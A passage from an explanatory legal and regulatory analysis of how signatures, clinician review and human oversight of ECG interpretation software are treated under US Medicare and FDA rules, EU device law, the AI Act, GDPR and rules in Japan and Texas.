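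Medicare has a clearer rule for a similar problem in teaching hospitals, where a senior doctor signs a reading by a resident (a doctor in specialist training). *ED Coding Update* explains that the senior doctor must indicate that they personally reviewed both the image and the resident's interpretation, and then agree with the interpretation or edit it. Medicare does not pay for a countersignature alone. Applying the same standard to software would settle most of the dispute. Writing "I reviewed the tracing and agree" instead of "agree" adds only a few words, and it at least commits the signer to a statement that could be false.

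### The professional standard, and who may sign

Writing for the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and the Heart Rhythm Society, Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007) stated in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* that "physician overreading and confirmation of computer-based ECGs is required". They accepted that the programs were improving, but were concerned that different programs could measure the same ECG differently enough to change the diagnosis.

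The sentence requires both over-reading and confirmation, so a click alone would not satisfy it. It does not specify how the physician should over-read. One cardiologist might interpret the tracing before looking at the software's answer, while another might start from the printed diagnosis and look for reasons to reject it. Both could fairly say they had over-read the ECG. The statement is professional guidance, not law, though a court may consider such guidance when deciding what a careful doctor would have done.

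The Heart Rhythm Society's website has a page for the 2007 *Recommendations*, which suggests that the society has not withdrawn them, but a newer statement may have replaced them. In any case, the requirement dates from a time when nearly all ECG software was rule-based.

The statement calls for a physician, as does Medicare's coverage policy. CMS's *Electrocardiographic Services* (2004) covers the review and interpretation of ECGs "only by a physician". It covers computer analysis only in circumstances where Medicare would cover other ECG services. The experienced technicians who came to over-read ECGs independently at the Mayo Clinic would not meet this policy. But the policy governs only what Medicare pays for and does not forbid anyone to read an ECG.

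No universal U.S. rule requires the physician who signs an ECG report to be a cardiologist. In 1995, cardiologists and radiologists argued that their training made them better qualified than emergency doctors to read ECGs and X-rays. CMS did not dispute the point about training, but said the law allowed it to check only whether Medicare covered the service, whether the patient needed it, and whether the state had licensed the physician to perform it. Congress had set special qualifications for reading mammograms, but not ECGs.

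NAOHP, an association for occupational health staff, gives similar advice to clinics that test workers. Citing the American College of Physicians, it says that competence depends on training and demonstrated ability, not specialty, and that the clinician remains responsible for the final interpretation even when software helps. NAOHP recommends calling in a cardiologist for dangerous findings, significant changes from an earlier ECG, symptoms that suggest heart disease, and unclear tracings that affect whether someone can safely do their job.

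Referring difficult cases is sensible as long as the clinic notices them. A clinician who misses a dangerous finding will not refer the patient because of it, so the arrangement depends on the first reader being good enough to know when to ask for help. A hospital can be stricter and allow only cardiologists to confirm ECGs. Another doctor's signature there might satisfy Medicare's payment rule but break the hospital's policy.

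### What makes an electronic signature valid

Electronic-signature laws mostly concern who signed and whether they intended to. In the US, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (ESIGN) prevents courts from rejecting a signature merely because it is electronic. It defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record, or logically associates with it, intending to sign. Forty-nine states have adopted a model law with much the same definition, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and New York has a similar statute. A cardiologist who logs in with a password and clicks "Confirm" can meet this test. If someone disputes the signature, the hospital has to show that the click was the cardiologist's act, for example by explaining its login procedure.

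Both ESIGN and the model law deal with business transactions, and it is not obvious that an internal ECG report is one. In practice, therefore, the Medicare rule on hospital records and the state's own rules on medical records probably matter more. Payers may ask for evidence as well. Noridian Medicare's *Electrocardiogram/Echocardiogram (ECG/EKG), Heart Monitoring Services* tells providers who send in electronic records to describe how their system creates a signature and include an example of how it looks. (The American device regulator has separate requirements, in 21 CFR Part 11, for electronic records kept under its own rules.)

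The European Union's 2014 eIDAS regulation defines three levels of electronic signature. A simple signature is any electronic data that someone uses to sign, such as a typed name or a click. An advanced signature must identify the signer, be uniquely linked to them, and make any later change to the document detectable. It must also use signing data that the signer can keep under their sole control with a high level of confidence. A qualified signature is an advanced signature that also requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider that has checked the signer's identity.

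Only a qualified signature automatically has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU. A court can't dismiss a simple or advanced signature just because it is electronic or isn't qualified, but whoever relies on it may have to prove more. National law largely determines which level of signature, if any, a medical report needs, so a click that is enough for an ECG report in one member state may not be enough in another.

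Even a qualified electronic signature shows only who signed the report and that its text has not changed since. A cardiologist could sign 60 reports without opening any of the tracings, and every signature would still be technically valid.

### What an unsigned reading can already do

A reading can have legal effect before anyone signs it, because doctors treat patients on unsigned readings every day and what they relied on matters legally. But until it is signed, the reading is not an authenticated entry under the Medicare rule, and the doctor cannot bill for it as a finished report.

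If two doctors bill Medicare for the same emergency ECG, it normally pays for the interpretation that contributed directly to the diagnosis and treatment. A cardiologist can qualify by telling the emergency doctor the result while the patient is still there and writing the report later. In that case, Medicare pays for a reading that was neither written down nor signed when the emergency doctor acted on it.

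Contractors may refuse to pay for a signed report that arrives too late. According to Palmetto GBA, they ignore whether the hospital calls a report its "official interpretation". An interpretation made hours or days after the patient's care doesn't meet the policy. If the treating doctor has also billed, the contractor can treat the later report as quality control for the hospital and recover any payment already made. But if only the later reader bills, the contractor presumes that the reading served the patient and normally pays.

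Suppose Medicare covers the woman in the invented case and both doctors bill. The emergency doctor read the ECG at 02:20 and used that reading to treat her, so Medicare would probably pay for it if the doctor wrote it up in full. Medicare would not normally pay for the cardiologist's report, which came more than seven hours later. But it allows payment for a second interpretation that changes the diagnosis, and the cardiologist had removed an infarct from the diagnosis and added a long QT interval. With the right billing code and supporting documents, the second claim could succeed too.

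Courts can also consider unsigned readings. The American federal rules of evidence allow a record of an opinion or diagnosis, signed or not, if somebody with knowledge made it at about the time of the event as a regular part of the organisation's work. State courts hear most malpractice cases, and most states have similar rules. An emergency doctor's unsigned note about an ECG could therefore be admissible, although the other side may argue that the missing signature makes it less trustworthy.

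The software's own reading raises a different issue, because no person made the statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed on a map was not hearsay, because the rule against hearsay applies only to statements by people. The party using such evidence still has to show that the process produces accurate results. For an ECG diagnosis, that would probably mean calling an expert to explain how reliable the program is.

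That hurdle is much lower if the only question is what the doctor saw. If the invented patient had developed a dangerous rhythm after the ondansetron, her lawyers and the hospital's would both want the unsigned 02:14 printout. The signed 09:40 report lists a prolonged QT interval, but the printout would show that nobody had told the emergency doctor about it.

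## How device regulators classify ECG software

A clinician's signature settles the status of one report but has no effect on the legal status of the program that drafted it. In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, and a program that reads an ECG for signs of atrial fibrillation clearly fits that definition. The maker sets this purpose before selling the program, while clinicians, who don't work for the maker, sign reports later, one patient at a time.

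Clinician review does not exempt an ECG program from device regulation under the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016. The Act took certain decision-support software for health professionals out of the definition of a device, but the software must meet all four of the Act's criteria, and an ECG program fails the first. Makers have had some reason to hope for an exemption when a cardiologist reviews every reading, because another criterion is that the professional can check the basis of the software's advice.

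### The four criteria

In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the US, explains how it interprets the criteria. The guidance is not binding, but the criteria are, because they come from the statute.

Under Criterion 1, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a "pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system". An ECG machine is such a system, and FDA counts the waveform and the QRS complex as patterns. Software fails the criterion even if it only turns the electrode signals into a waveform or measures the heart rate from one.

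Criterion 2 requires the software to work on medical information. FDA takes this to mean roughly what clinicians share when discussing a patient, such as symptoms, a blood pressure reading or a discharge summary, as well as guidelines and published studies.

Under Criterion 3, the software must support a health professional or give them recommendations. Software can meet this criterion by listing possible treatments, but not by giving a specific diagnosis or instruction. Software that advises patients also fails it, so an ECG app on a watch would be a device for this reason as well.

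Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends that makers identify the data the software uses, describe in plain language how they developed and validated it, and show the user when a patient's data are missing or unexpected.

A promise of clinician review can help software meet only Criterion 4, which concerns whether the clinician can check the software's reasoning. One of FDA's examples is software that detects arrhythmias in the waveform from an already cleared ECG device. FDA says this software fails the first three criteria. It also says readers may assume that an example meets any criterion FDA does not expressly say it fails. The software is therefore assumed to meet Criterion 4, but it is still a device.

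| Criterion | Detects arrhythmias in a waveform | Flags a heart attack from reported ST changes and blood enzymes | Lists treatments for atrial fibrillation already diagnosed in a Holter report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No analysis of images, signals or patterns | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| 2. Works on medical information | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| 3. Recommends, without a specific diagnosis or instruction | Fails | Fails | Meets |
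| 4. Lets the professional review the basis | Meets, by assumption | Fails | Depends on what it shows the doctor |
| Result | Device | Device | May be exempt |

### When a reading becomes medical information

If a clinician annotates an ECG report with "the patient shows signs of Atrial Fibrillation", FDA regards the annotated report as medical information. A program can use that diagnosis to offer the doctor a ranked list of treatments and still meet Criterion 1, but a program that detects atrial fibrillation from the waveform fails it.

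It is less clear whether an unsigned reading counts as medical information. FDA's example specifies an annotation by a health professional. But FDA also generally accepts device results as medical information, provided that their use is consistent with the labelling, and ECG software labelling commonly warns against acting on a reading that no clinician has reviewed. A treatment program that used unconfirmed readings would therefore have a weak claim to be using medical information. If that is right, a cardiologist's confirmation can affect the regulatory status of a program that uses the reading, but not that of the ECG software itself.

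Copying measurements into the medical record doesn't turn them into medical information. FDA gives the example of software that takes five consecutive RR intervals (the times between beats) from Holter data in a patient's record. These intervals are still a pattern, so the software is a device whether it diagnoses atrial fibrillation or only reports a possible irregularity and recommends more tests. By contrast, a single blood pressure reading from a clinic visit is medical information. FDA acknowledges a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling.

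FDA can class software as a device even if it never analyzes the ECG waveform. For example, a program might combine ST elevation listed in an ECG report with a laboratory finding of raised cardiac enzymes, proteins that leak from damaged heart muscle, and identify the patient as possibly having a heart attack. Under FDA's convention, this program meets the first two criteria, but FDA still classes it as a device because it gives a specific diagnosis and the doctor would have to decide quickly.

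These distinctions could soon matter for software that drafts reports. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with one recommended diagnosis, provided a professional finalises the summary and the program meets the other criteria. This policy does not cover programs that analyse the image itself. By analogy, a language model that tidied up a cardiologist's findings might go unregulated in the US, but ATRIA, the South Korean system that runs its own ECG models before drafting, would not.

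### Urgency and the 2026 revision

FDA defines automation bias as people's tendency to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. It separates errors of commission, where the clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted them to. FDA says urgency makes both worse because the clinician has too little time to weigh other information. It therefore does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet Criterion 4, however clearly the screen shows the reasoning.

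In another pair of examples, FDA's treatment depends on how soon the predicted event would occur. A program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test falls within FDA's policy of leniency. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, FDA will regulate it.

The 2026 guidance replaced a version from September 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 text, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. FDA made some concessions. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that urgency no longer counts under Criterion 3 but still counts under Criterion 4. FDA also now overlooks a failure of Criterion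 3 if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It published the revision on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction that removed leftover mentions of time-critical decision-making from two pages.

Lawyers have disagreed about how much the updates change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental, whereas Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift in how FDA regulates digital health. Cooley's description fits ECG software better, because the new leniency applies only to software that meets Criterion 1, and FDA can't remove the words "pattern or signal" from the statute.

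Sheppard Mullin also notes that on 7 January FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The version of the decision-support guidance that FDA issued three weeks later still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

### How clinician review enters the intended use

Once ECG software counts as a device, clinician review reappears in its intended use, the maker's statement of what the product is for and who should use it. There are many such statements to examine. In *Cardiology AI* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics counted 97 AI software devices that FDA's cardiovascular reviewers had cleared by the end of March 2026, of which 48 analysed ECGs.

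One recent example is KAI 12L, the set of deep-learning models in AliveCor's handheld Kardia 12L recorder. AliveCor (2026) announced on 13 January that FDA had cleared new findings for it, bringing the total to 39. FDA's letter of 9 January is for Corvair Monza, which is almost certainly the same software under its regulatory name, since the maker, month and wording of the indications match. According to HCPLive (2026), the five additions are a short PR interval, left axis deviation, right axis deviation, and atrial and ventricular bigeminy (an extra beat after every normal one). The earlier version had 35 findings, including plain "bigeminy", which would give 39 if the two specific kinds replaced the general one.

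In the clearance summary published by FDA (2026), AliveCor describes the software's output as "an initial automated interpretation" that a professional may confirm, edit or delete. The analyses "are considered unconfirmed and must be reviewed by a qualified physician", and they should not be used for clinical action until a qualified professional "capable of independently interpreting the ECG signal" has reviewed them.

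So the physician must review the reading, but any professional able to read an ECG unaided can do the review before treatment, even if a cardiologist signs the final report. In the invented case of the woman with chest pain, the emergency doctor who read the tracing at 02:20 would meet the condition for treating her, seven hours before anyone signed the report. A doctor who can't interpret an ECG unaided would not meet it, even with the power to sign.

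The condition mainly constrains AliveCor. FDA does not supervise how individual doctors read ECGs, but it controls what a maker may claim. FDA reminds the company in its letter that a major change to the intended use needs a new submission, so AliveCor would have to file one before selling the software as a replacement for the physician's reading.

AliveCor's *Instructions for Use for Kardia 12L System* shows that review can be harder than the standard wording suggests. The recorder measures only four leads. It calculates four more exactly, and an algorithm synthesises the remaining four chest leads so that the sheet looks like an ordinary 12-lead ECG. AliveCor warns that doctors must not base any decision on the synthesised leads, which can miss important findings. The software does not use them, and a careful reviewer has to disregard them too, despite the sheet's ordinary appearance.

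The software also computes two sets of results for every recording. "Symptomatic" mode, for patients with chest pain or palpitations, catches more disease but also raises more false alarms, and "asymptomatic" mode does the reverse. The program that displays the ECG determines which set the clinician sees. Two doctors could therefore receive different readings of the same ten-second recording, and both readings would be within the software's intended use.

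### What AliveCor had to test

AliveCor tested the software without clinician review. It ran a large set of ECGs through the program and compared the output with a known reference, counting the diagnoses the program found and missed and measuring the errors in its intervals. According to the summary, no clinical testing "was required or conducted". FDA did not ask the company to show how accurately clinicians read ECGs with the software, or how many of its mistakes they correct.

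The reason is that AliveCor used a 510(k) notification, in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. AliveCor compared the 2026 version with the 2024 version, Corvair. Innolitics' *K231010 · AliveCor, Inc. · MHX · Jun 7, 2024 · Cardiovascular*, a copy of the earlier clearance, shows that Corvair was compared with GE's 12SL program. All three have the same condition of clinician review. Because this review is part of the intended use of both devices in each comparison, the 510(k) process does not test the reviewer's contribution.

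This is reasonable as long as clinicians catch a deep-learning model's errors as easily as an older program's. AliveCor said the main differences between its software and GE's included the type of model and the use of four leads instead of 12, and argued that accuracy testing addressed these differences. But accuracy testing of the software can't show whether its mistakes are harder for clinicians to spot, and a neural network has no published rules like GE's to help them trace those mistakes.

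Accuracy also varies widely between the findings in a single product. In one test on Mayo Clinic recordings, AliveCor's software found 87.3 percent of atrial fibrillation cases, and 94.0 percent of its atrial fibrillation readings were correct. It did much worse on high-degree heart block, in which some or all beats fail to pass from the atria to the ventricles. On recordings from Emory University Hospital, with the default leads and in asymptomatic mode, it found 8.9 percent of cases, and 0.7 percent of its warnings were correct. The software still passed because AliveCor had set no minimum for the share of cases found. AliveCor required only that the software correctly rule out the condition in at least 95 percent of patients without it, and the software did so in 99.0 percent.

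In AliveCor's best published result for high-degree block, the software found 64.4 percent of cases, on Mayo recordings with the other leads and in symptomatic mode. A count such as "39 determinations" therefore includes some that a clinician can rely on and at least one where the clinician has to catch many cases that the software misses, although the intended-use statement prescribes the same review for all of them.

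FDA also approved a plan under which AliveCor may retrain the models on new data without another submission. The inputs, type of output and intended use must stay the same. AliveCor must lock each new version before release and show that it performs at least as well overall as the original. A new version may therefore make different errors from the ones clinicians are used to. AliveCor must publish the new performance figures and notify the companies that build the software into their products, which can then tell users.

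### Classes in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption. It counts software as a device if the maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or prediction, no matter who signs the result. Each device then falls into one of four risk classes, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III.

Rule 11 of the regulation governs software that provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". This wording implies that someone other than the software takes the decision, so a cardiologist's review of the output can hardly exempt the software from the rule.

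| Worst effect that a decision based on the software could have | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

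A literal reading of the table would put almost any program that looks for infarcts in class III, because a doctor who trusts a false "normal" could send a dying patient home. Regulators have been less strict. In its 2019 guidance on software, the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities, put an app that analyses heartbeats and informs a physician of abnormalities in class IIb if it guides the diagnosis. The group also considers how much the information contributes to a decision, and ranks software that makes the diagnosis above software that only informs the doctor. The clinician's role can therefore lower the class, but not below IIa.

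The maker of an ordinary class I device can declare for itself that the device complies, but a device in class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that inspects makers and their evidence. An AI device that needs this certificate also counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which has its own rules on human oversight. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Rule 11, so some devices may move to a lower class.

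A product's boundaries can also differ between the US and European systems. In the US, AliveCor offers its analysis program as a separate component that other makers can build into their own products, but its European manual describes the program as an inseparable part of AliveCor's recording app.

European law requires a clinical evaluation for every device, whereas a 510(k) can include no clinical testing, but a maker can base much of the European evaluation on published studies and tests against stored recordings. Rule 11 does not require a trial in which clinicians read ECGs with and without the software. A notified body could reasonably ask for one when the maker relies on the clinician to control the risk of a wrong reading.

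### Standards for measuring accuracy

US and European regulators rely on technical standards to specify how to test a device. These standards are usually voluntary, but a maker that follows an accepted one doesn't have to justify its own methods.

An international standard from 2003 required makers of ECG software to test the accuracy of diagnostic statements such as "inferior infarct". Young explains in *Standard for Automated ECG Interpretation* that later standards omitted this requirement. A maker could therefore comply with the standard for ECG machines without measuring how often its program's diagnoses were right. Makers may still present such figures to FDA, as AliveCor's submission shows, but the figures are hard to compare without a common test.

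A new standard, IEC 80601-2-86, is meant to close the gap. Young, describing it when it was still a draft, expected it to merge three international standards (for diagnostic machines, patient monitors and ambulatory recorders) and to incorporate three American ones. The tests would depend on the program's intended use, not the type of machine it runs on. A program that makes 12-lead diagnoses would undergo the same tests in a bedside monitor as in an ECG cart, and programs that only analyse rhythm would undergo different ones. FDA's January 2026 summary for AliveCor still refers to the older standard for diagnostic machines, IEC 60601-2-25.

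Young reports that the committee for the new standard had accepted only two collections of test data, the long-established CSE and CTS, because no suitable replacement existed. CSE comes from the European project that published its comparison of programs in 1991. Both collections have well-known limitations, but they are the only way to test every maker's program on the same recordings. AliveCor used CSE to test its interval measurements, and its QT measurements differed from the reference by an average of 1.2 milliseconds, within the permitted 20. For deep-learning models, Young recommends additional recordings that represent the maker's intended patients.

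Results from private collections can be hard to interpret, as AliveCor's results for premature ventricular beats (early beats that start in the ventricles) show. With the same leads and mode, the software found 77.5 percent of cases in the Emory recordings and 82.5 percent in the Mayo recordings. But only 11.6 percent of its positive readings were counted as correct at Emory, compared with 73.5 percent at Mayo. The published figures imply that about 1 percent of the Emory recordings had this diagnosis on file, compared with about 7 percent at Mayo. Emory's patients may have had fewer early beats, or its physicians may have seen them but not recorded them, in which case many of the software's apparent errors were correct readings.

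## Human oversight as a legal duty

AliveCor made clinician review a condition in its own statement of intended use. European law is turning this kind of review into a duty in its own right, called human oversight. Unlike a signature, which is a recorded act, human oversight means that a person can understand, question and override a system's output, and has the job of doing so.

A clinician can sign an ECG report without overseeing the software, or oversee the software without signing. If an ECG system let cardiologists sign the software's reading but not change it, they would sign every report without overseeing the software. An emergency doctor who looks at the tracing, rejects the printed "STEMI" and treats the patient for something else has overseen the software without signing anything.

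### What the maker must build in

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has the most detailed oversight rules. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It divides the duties between the provider, usually the maker, and the deployer, whoever uses the system professionally, such as a hospital.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Makers can build safeguards into the product or specify ones for the hospital to carry out. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table are not legal requirements.

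| What the overseer must be able to do | How ECG software could allow it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and spot malfunctions | The manual gives the share of heart-block cases that the software misses |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training warns that readers tend to accept a printed diagnosis |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen explains what a confidence score of 80 percent means |
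| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The clinician can delete or rewrite any line of the reading |
| Stop the system safely | The hospital can turn off automatic readings and go on recording ECGs |

Under the entry on automation bias, the maker has to help clinicians stay aware of the bias but doesn't have to show that they resist it. A maker might therefore argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for reducing the bias as asymmetric, because the duty to make this awareness possible falls on providers.

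Article 14 also contains a much stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 has no similar rule for diagnosis, so it does not require anyone to verify an ECG reading before a doctor acts on it.

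If a cardiologist confirms a reading without opening the tracing, the maker has probably complied as long as the cardiologist could easily have opened it and changed the reading. But the maker also has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and it is easy to foresee that some cardiologists will confirm readings without looking at the tracing. A maker that offers a button for signing 60 normal readings at once would have some trouble arguing that it designed the product for effective oversight.

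### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties as deployer. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the maker's instructions and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to believe that the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must promptly tell the maker or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

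These duties fall on the hospital, not on the cardiologist it employs. But a cardiologist who runs a private practice is the deployer and has to meet them personally.

A hospital might breach Article 26 if its cardiologists confirm readings without looking at the ECGs. If the manufacturer's instructions require a qualified physician to review every reading, and the hospital knows this isn't happening, it is not following the instructions. The duty to give "support" could matter just as much. A cardiologist who has ten minutes to confirm 60 ECGs has ten seconds for each, which is as long as the recording. That would be hard to call adequate support, however well qualified the cardiologist is. The hospital's best defence is that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources and sets no minimum time per reading.

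### When ECG software is high-risk

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk AI systems. Most AI-based diagnostic ECG software is high-risk because it needs a notified body's certificate. A model that a hospital builds for its own patients can be exempt from certification under device law. It would then probably not be high-risk, although its mistakes could be just as dangerous.

It is less clear whether a rule-based program is an AI system. The Act's definition covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, but includes systems that reason from encoded expert knowledge. A 2026 amendment also gives notified bodies a code for AI based on "expert and knowledge-based systems". GE's program, with its published thresholds, could fit either description. A hospital might therefore have oversight duties for a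 deep-learning model but not for the older program on another ECG cart, even though its clinicians could trust both too readily.

The Act also lists high-risk uses in Annex III, including emergency triage of patients. A program that used ECGs to decide whom an emergency department should see first might be high-risk on that ground too. The hospital would then have to tell patients that it was using the system, which Article 26 does not require for ordinary ECG software.

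### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates below come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
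| 2 February 2025 | A duty to promote staff's understanding of AI, which the Omnibus later weakened |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law already gives equivalent protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for medical devices, including Articles 14 and 26 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

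Much of the ECG software in European hospitals could remain outside these rules even after August 2028. If a maker puts one unit of a model on the EU market before then, it can keep selling that model without further certification until the design changes significantly. The exemption covers both the maker and the hospitals that use the product. The 2030 deadline may apply to public hospitals if they count as public authorities. It is also unclear whether retraining the software on new data counts as a significant design change, which matters for makers that plan regular updates.

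The Commission's decision in 2027 could narrow the rules further. The Commission may limit the Act's requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law already protects patients equally well, as long as overall protection does not fall. These articles include the maker's oversight duty in Article 14, but not the hospital's in Article 26.

Until the high-risk rules apply, the Act requires little of a hospital that uses ECG software. The hospital's main duty is to train staff, and the Omnibus has loosened it. Organisations originally had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

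### The pending reform of device law

A separate bill to revise device law could remove medical devices from most of the Act before Articles 14 and 26 apply to them. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December 2025, would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, according to the text quoted by CPME (2026), an association of European doctors. Products in Section A must meet the high-risk rules directly. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in Section B, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them.

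The Commission would keep the power to adopt specific rules for AI devices later, according to *AI in Medicine* (2026) from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard. *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a review by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, says the Commission would have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account in those rules. Some form of oversight rule is therefore likely, but its content is not yet known.

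The question seemed settled in May 2026, when the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on the Omnibus. They kept medical devices in Section A and moved only machinery out of it. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reports that the Parliament had wanted to put the AI rules into the law for each sector, but the Council prevailed. The device bill then reopened the question, and in September TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* warned that human oversight was among the requirements that would no longer apply directly under the bill. TÜV-Verband represents testing organisations, which have a commercial interest in strict rules, but its reading of the bill is correct.

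On 3 December the Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian report based on the committee's press release, says members want to remove requirements that appear in both laws and want the Commission to propose rules tailored to AI devices. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which it could start negotiating with the Council.

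As the law stands, Articles 14 and 26 will apply to new ECG devices from August 2028, but the reform could still prevent this. The hospital's duty seems more likely to be lost than the maker's. Device law already regulates how makers design their products and what instructions they supply, so the Commission could add an equivalent of Article 14 to it fairly easily. Device law covers much less of how a hospital staffs its ECG service. The committee appears to have noticed this problem, because it also wants health institutions to have rules on documenting and overseeing high-risk devices.

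### When the human involvement is only nominal

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is already in force, and it covers rule-based programs as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are especially narrow for health data. To use one, a hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with safeguards for the patient.

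Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities revised in 2018, a cardiologist's approval takes an ECG reading outside the article only if the human involvement is meaningful. The cardiologist must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the cardiologist routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

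A cardiologist who confirms an ECG without looking at it has the authority and the competence but has considered none of the data, so the confirmation doesn't count under the guidelines' test. This is stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act, which concerns what the overseer is able to do, not what they did with a particular patient. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

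In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice widened the meaning of "decision" in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have been required to.

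An ECG reading resembles the credit score in that a program assesses a person and someone else acts on the result. If a false "normal" sends a patient home with an infarct, the effect is at least as serious as being refused a loan. The closest parallel is a company that analyses Holter recordings by software and sends the results to general practitioners, who nearly always follow them. If the company's own clinicians confirm the results without looking at them, the company might be making automated decisions, even though a doctor signs every report and another doctor treats the patient.

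The argument is weaker for a hospital's emergency department. Doctors there usually weigh the ECG against symptoms and blood tests, so the printed reading may have little effect on their decision. The hospital also runs the software itself, so the patient knows whom to ask, although the hospital may be unable to explain a deep-learning model it bought. A court would probably look at how often the software's reading determined what happened next. The Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, but those changes were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

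### Rules that name the clinician

Some rules outside the EU focus on the clinician. In Japan, Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act allows only doctors to practise medicine. On 19 December 2018, the health ministry issued a notice on how this applies to programs that use AI to support diagnosis or treatment. The ministry said that the doctor is still the one who diagnoses and treats, and is responsible for the final judgement.

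Under the Japanese notice, an ECG program is not practising medicine without a licence, because the diagnosis is legally the doctor's. A doctor who confirms a reading without looking at it is therefore responsible for a judgement they never made, and can't defend themselves by saying that the program decided. But the notice does little to improve the result, because it does not set out how the doctor should review the output or how much time the hospital should allow.

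Texas law expressly requires review. Senate Bill 1188, in force since 1 September 2025, allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they act within their licence, no other law forbids that use, and they review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, starting at $5,000 for a negligent violation.

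A Texas cardiologist who signed 60 AI readings without opening any of them would have trouble claiming to have reviewed the records. The law is less clear about a cardiologist who reads the words "Normal sinus rhythm" on each report but never looks at the tracing. Taken literally, the requirement is met, because the AI created only the words and the cardiologist has therefore reviewed the record "created with" AI, even though the words alone can't show whether the software was right. The reference to medical records standards doesn't clearly settle the question, because those standards are for keeping good records, not for reading ECGs. A court or the board could still decide that a review must include the tracing, which would be the more sensible interpretation.

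### Whether the law requires good oversight

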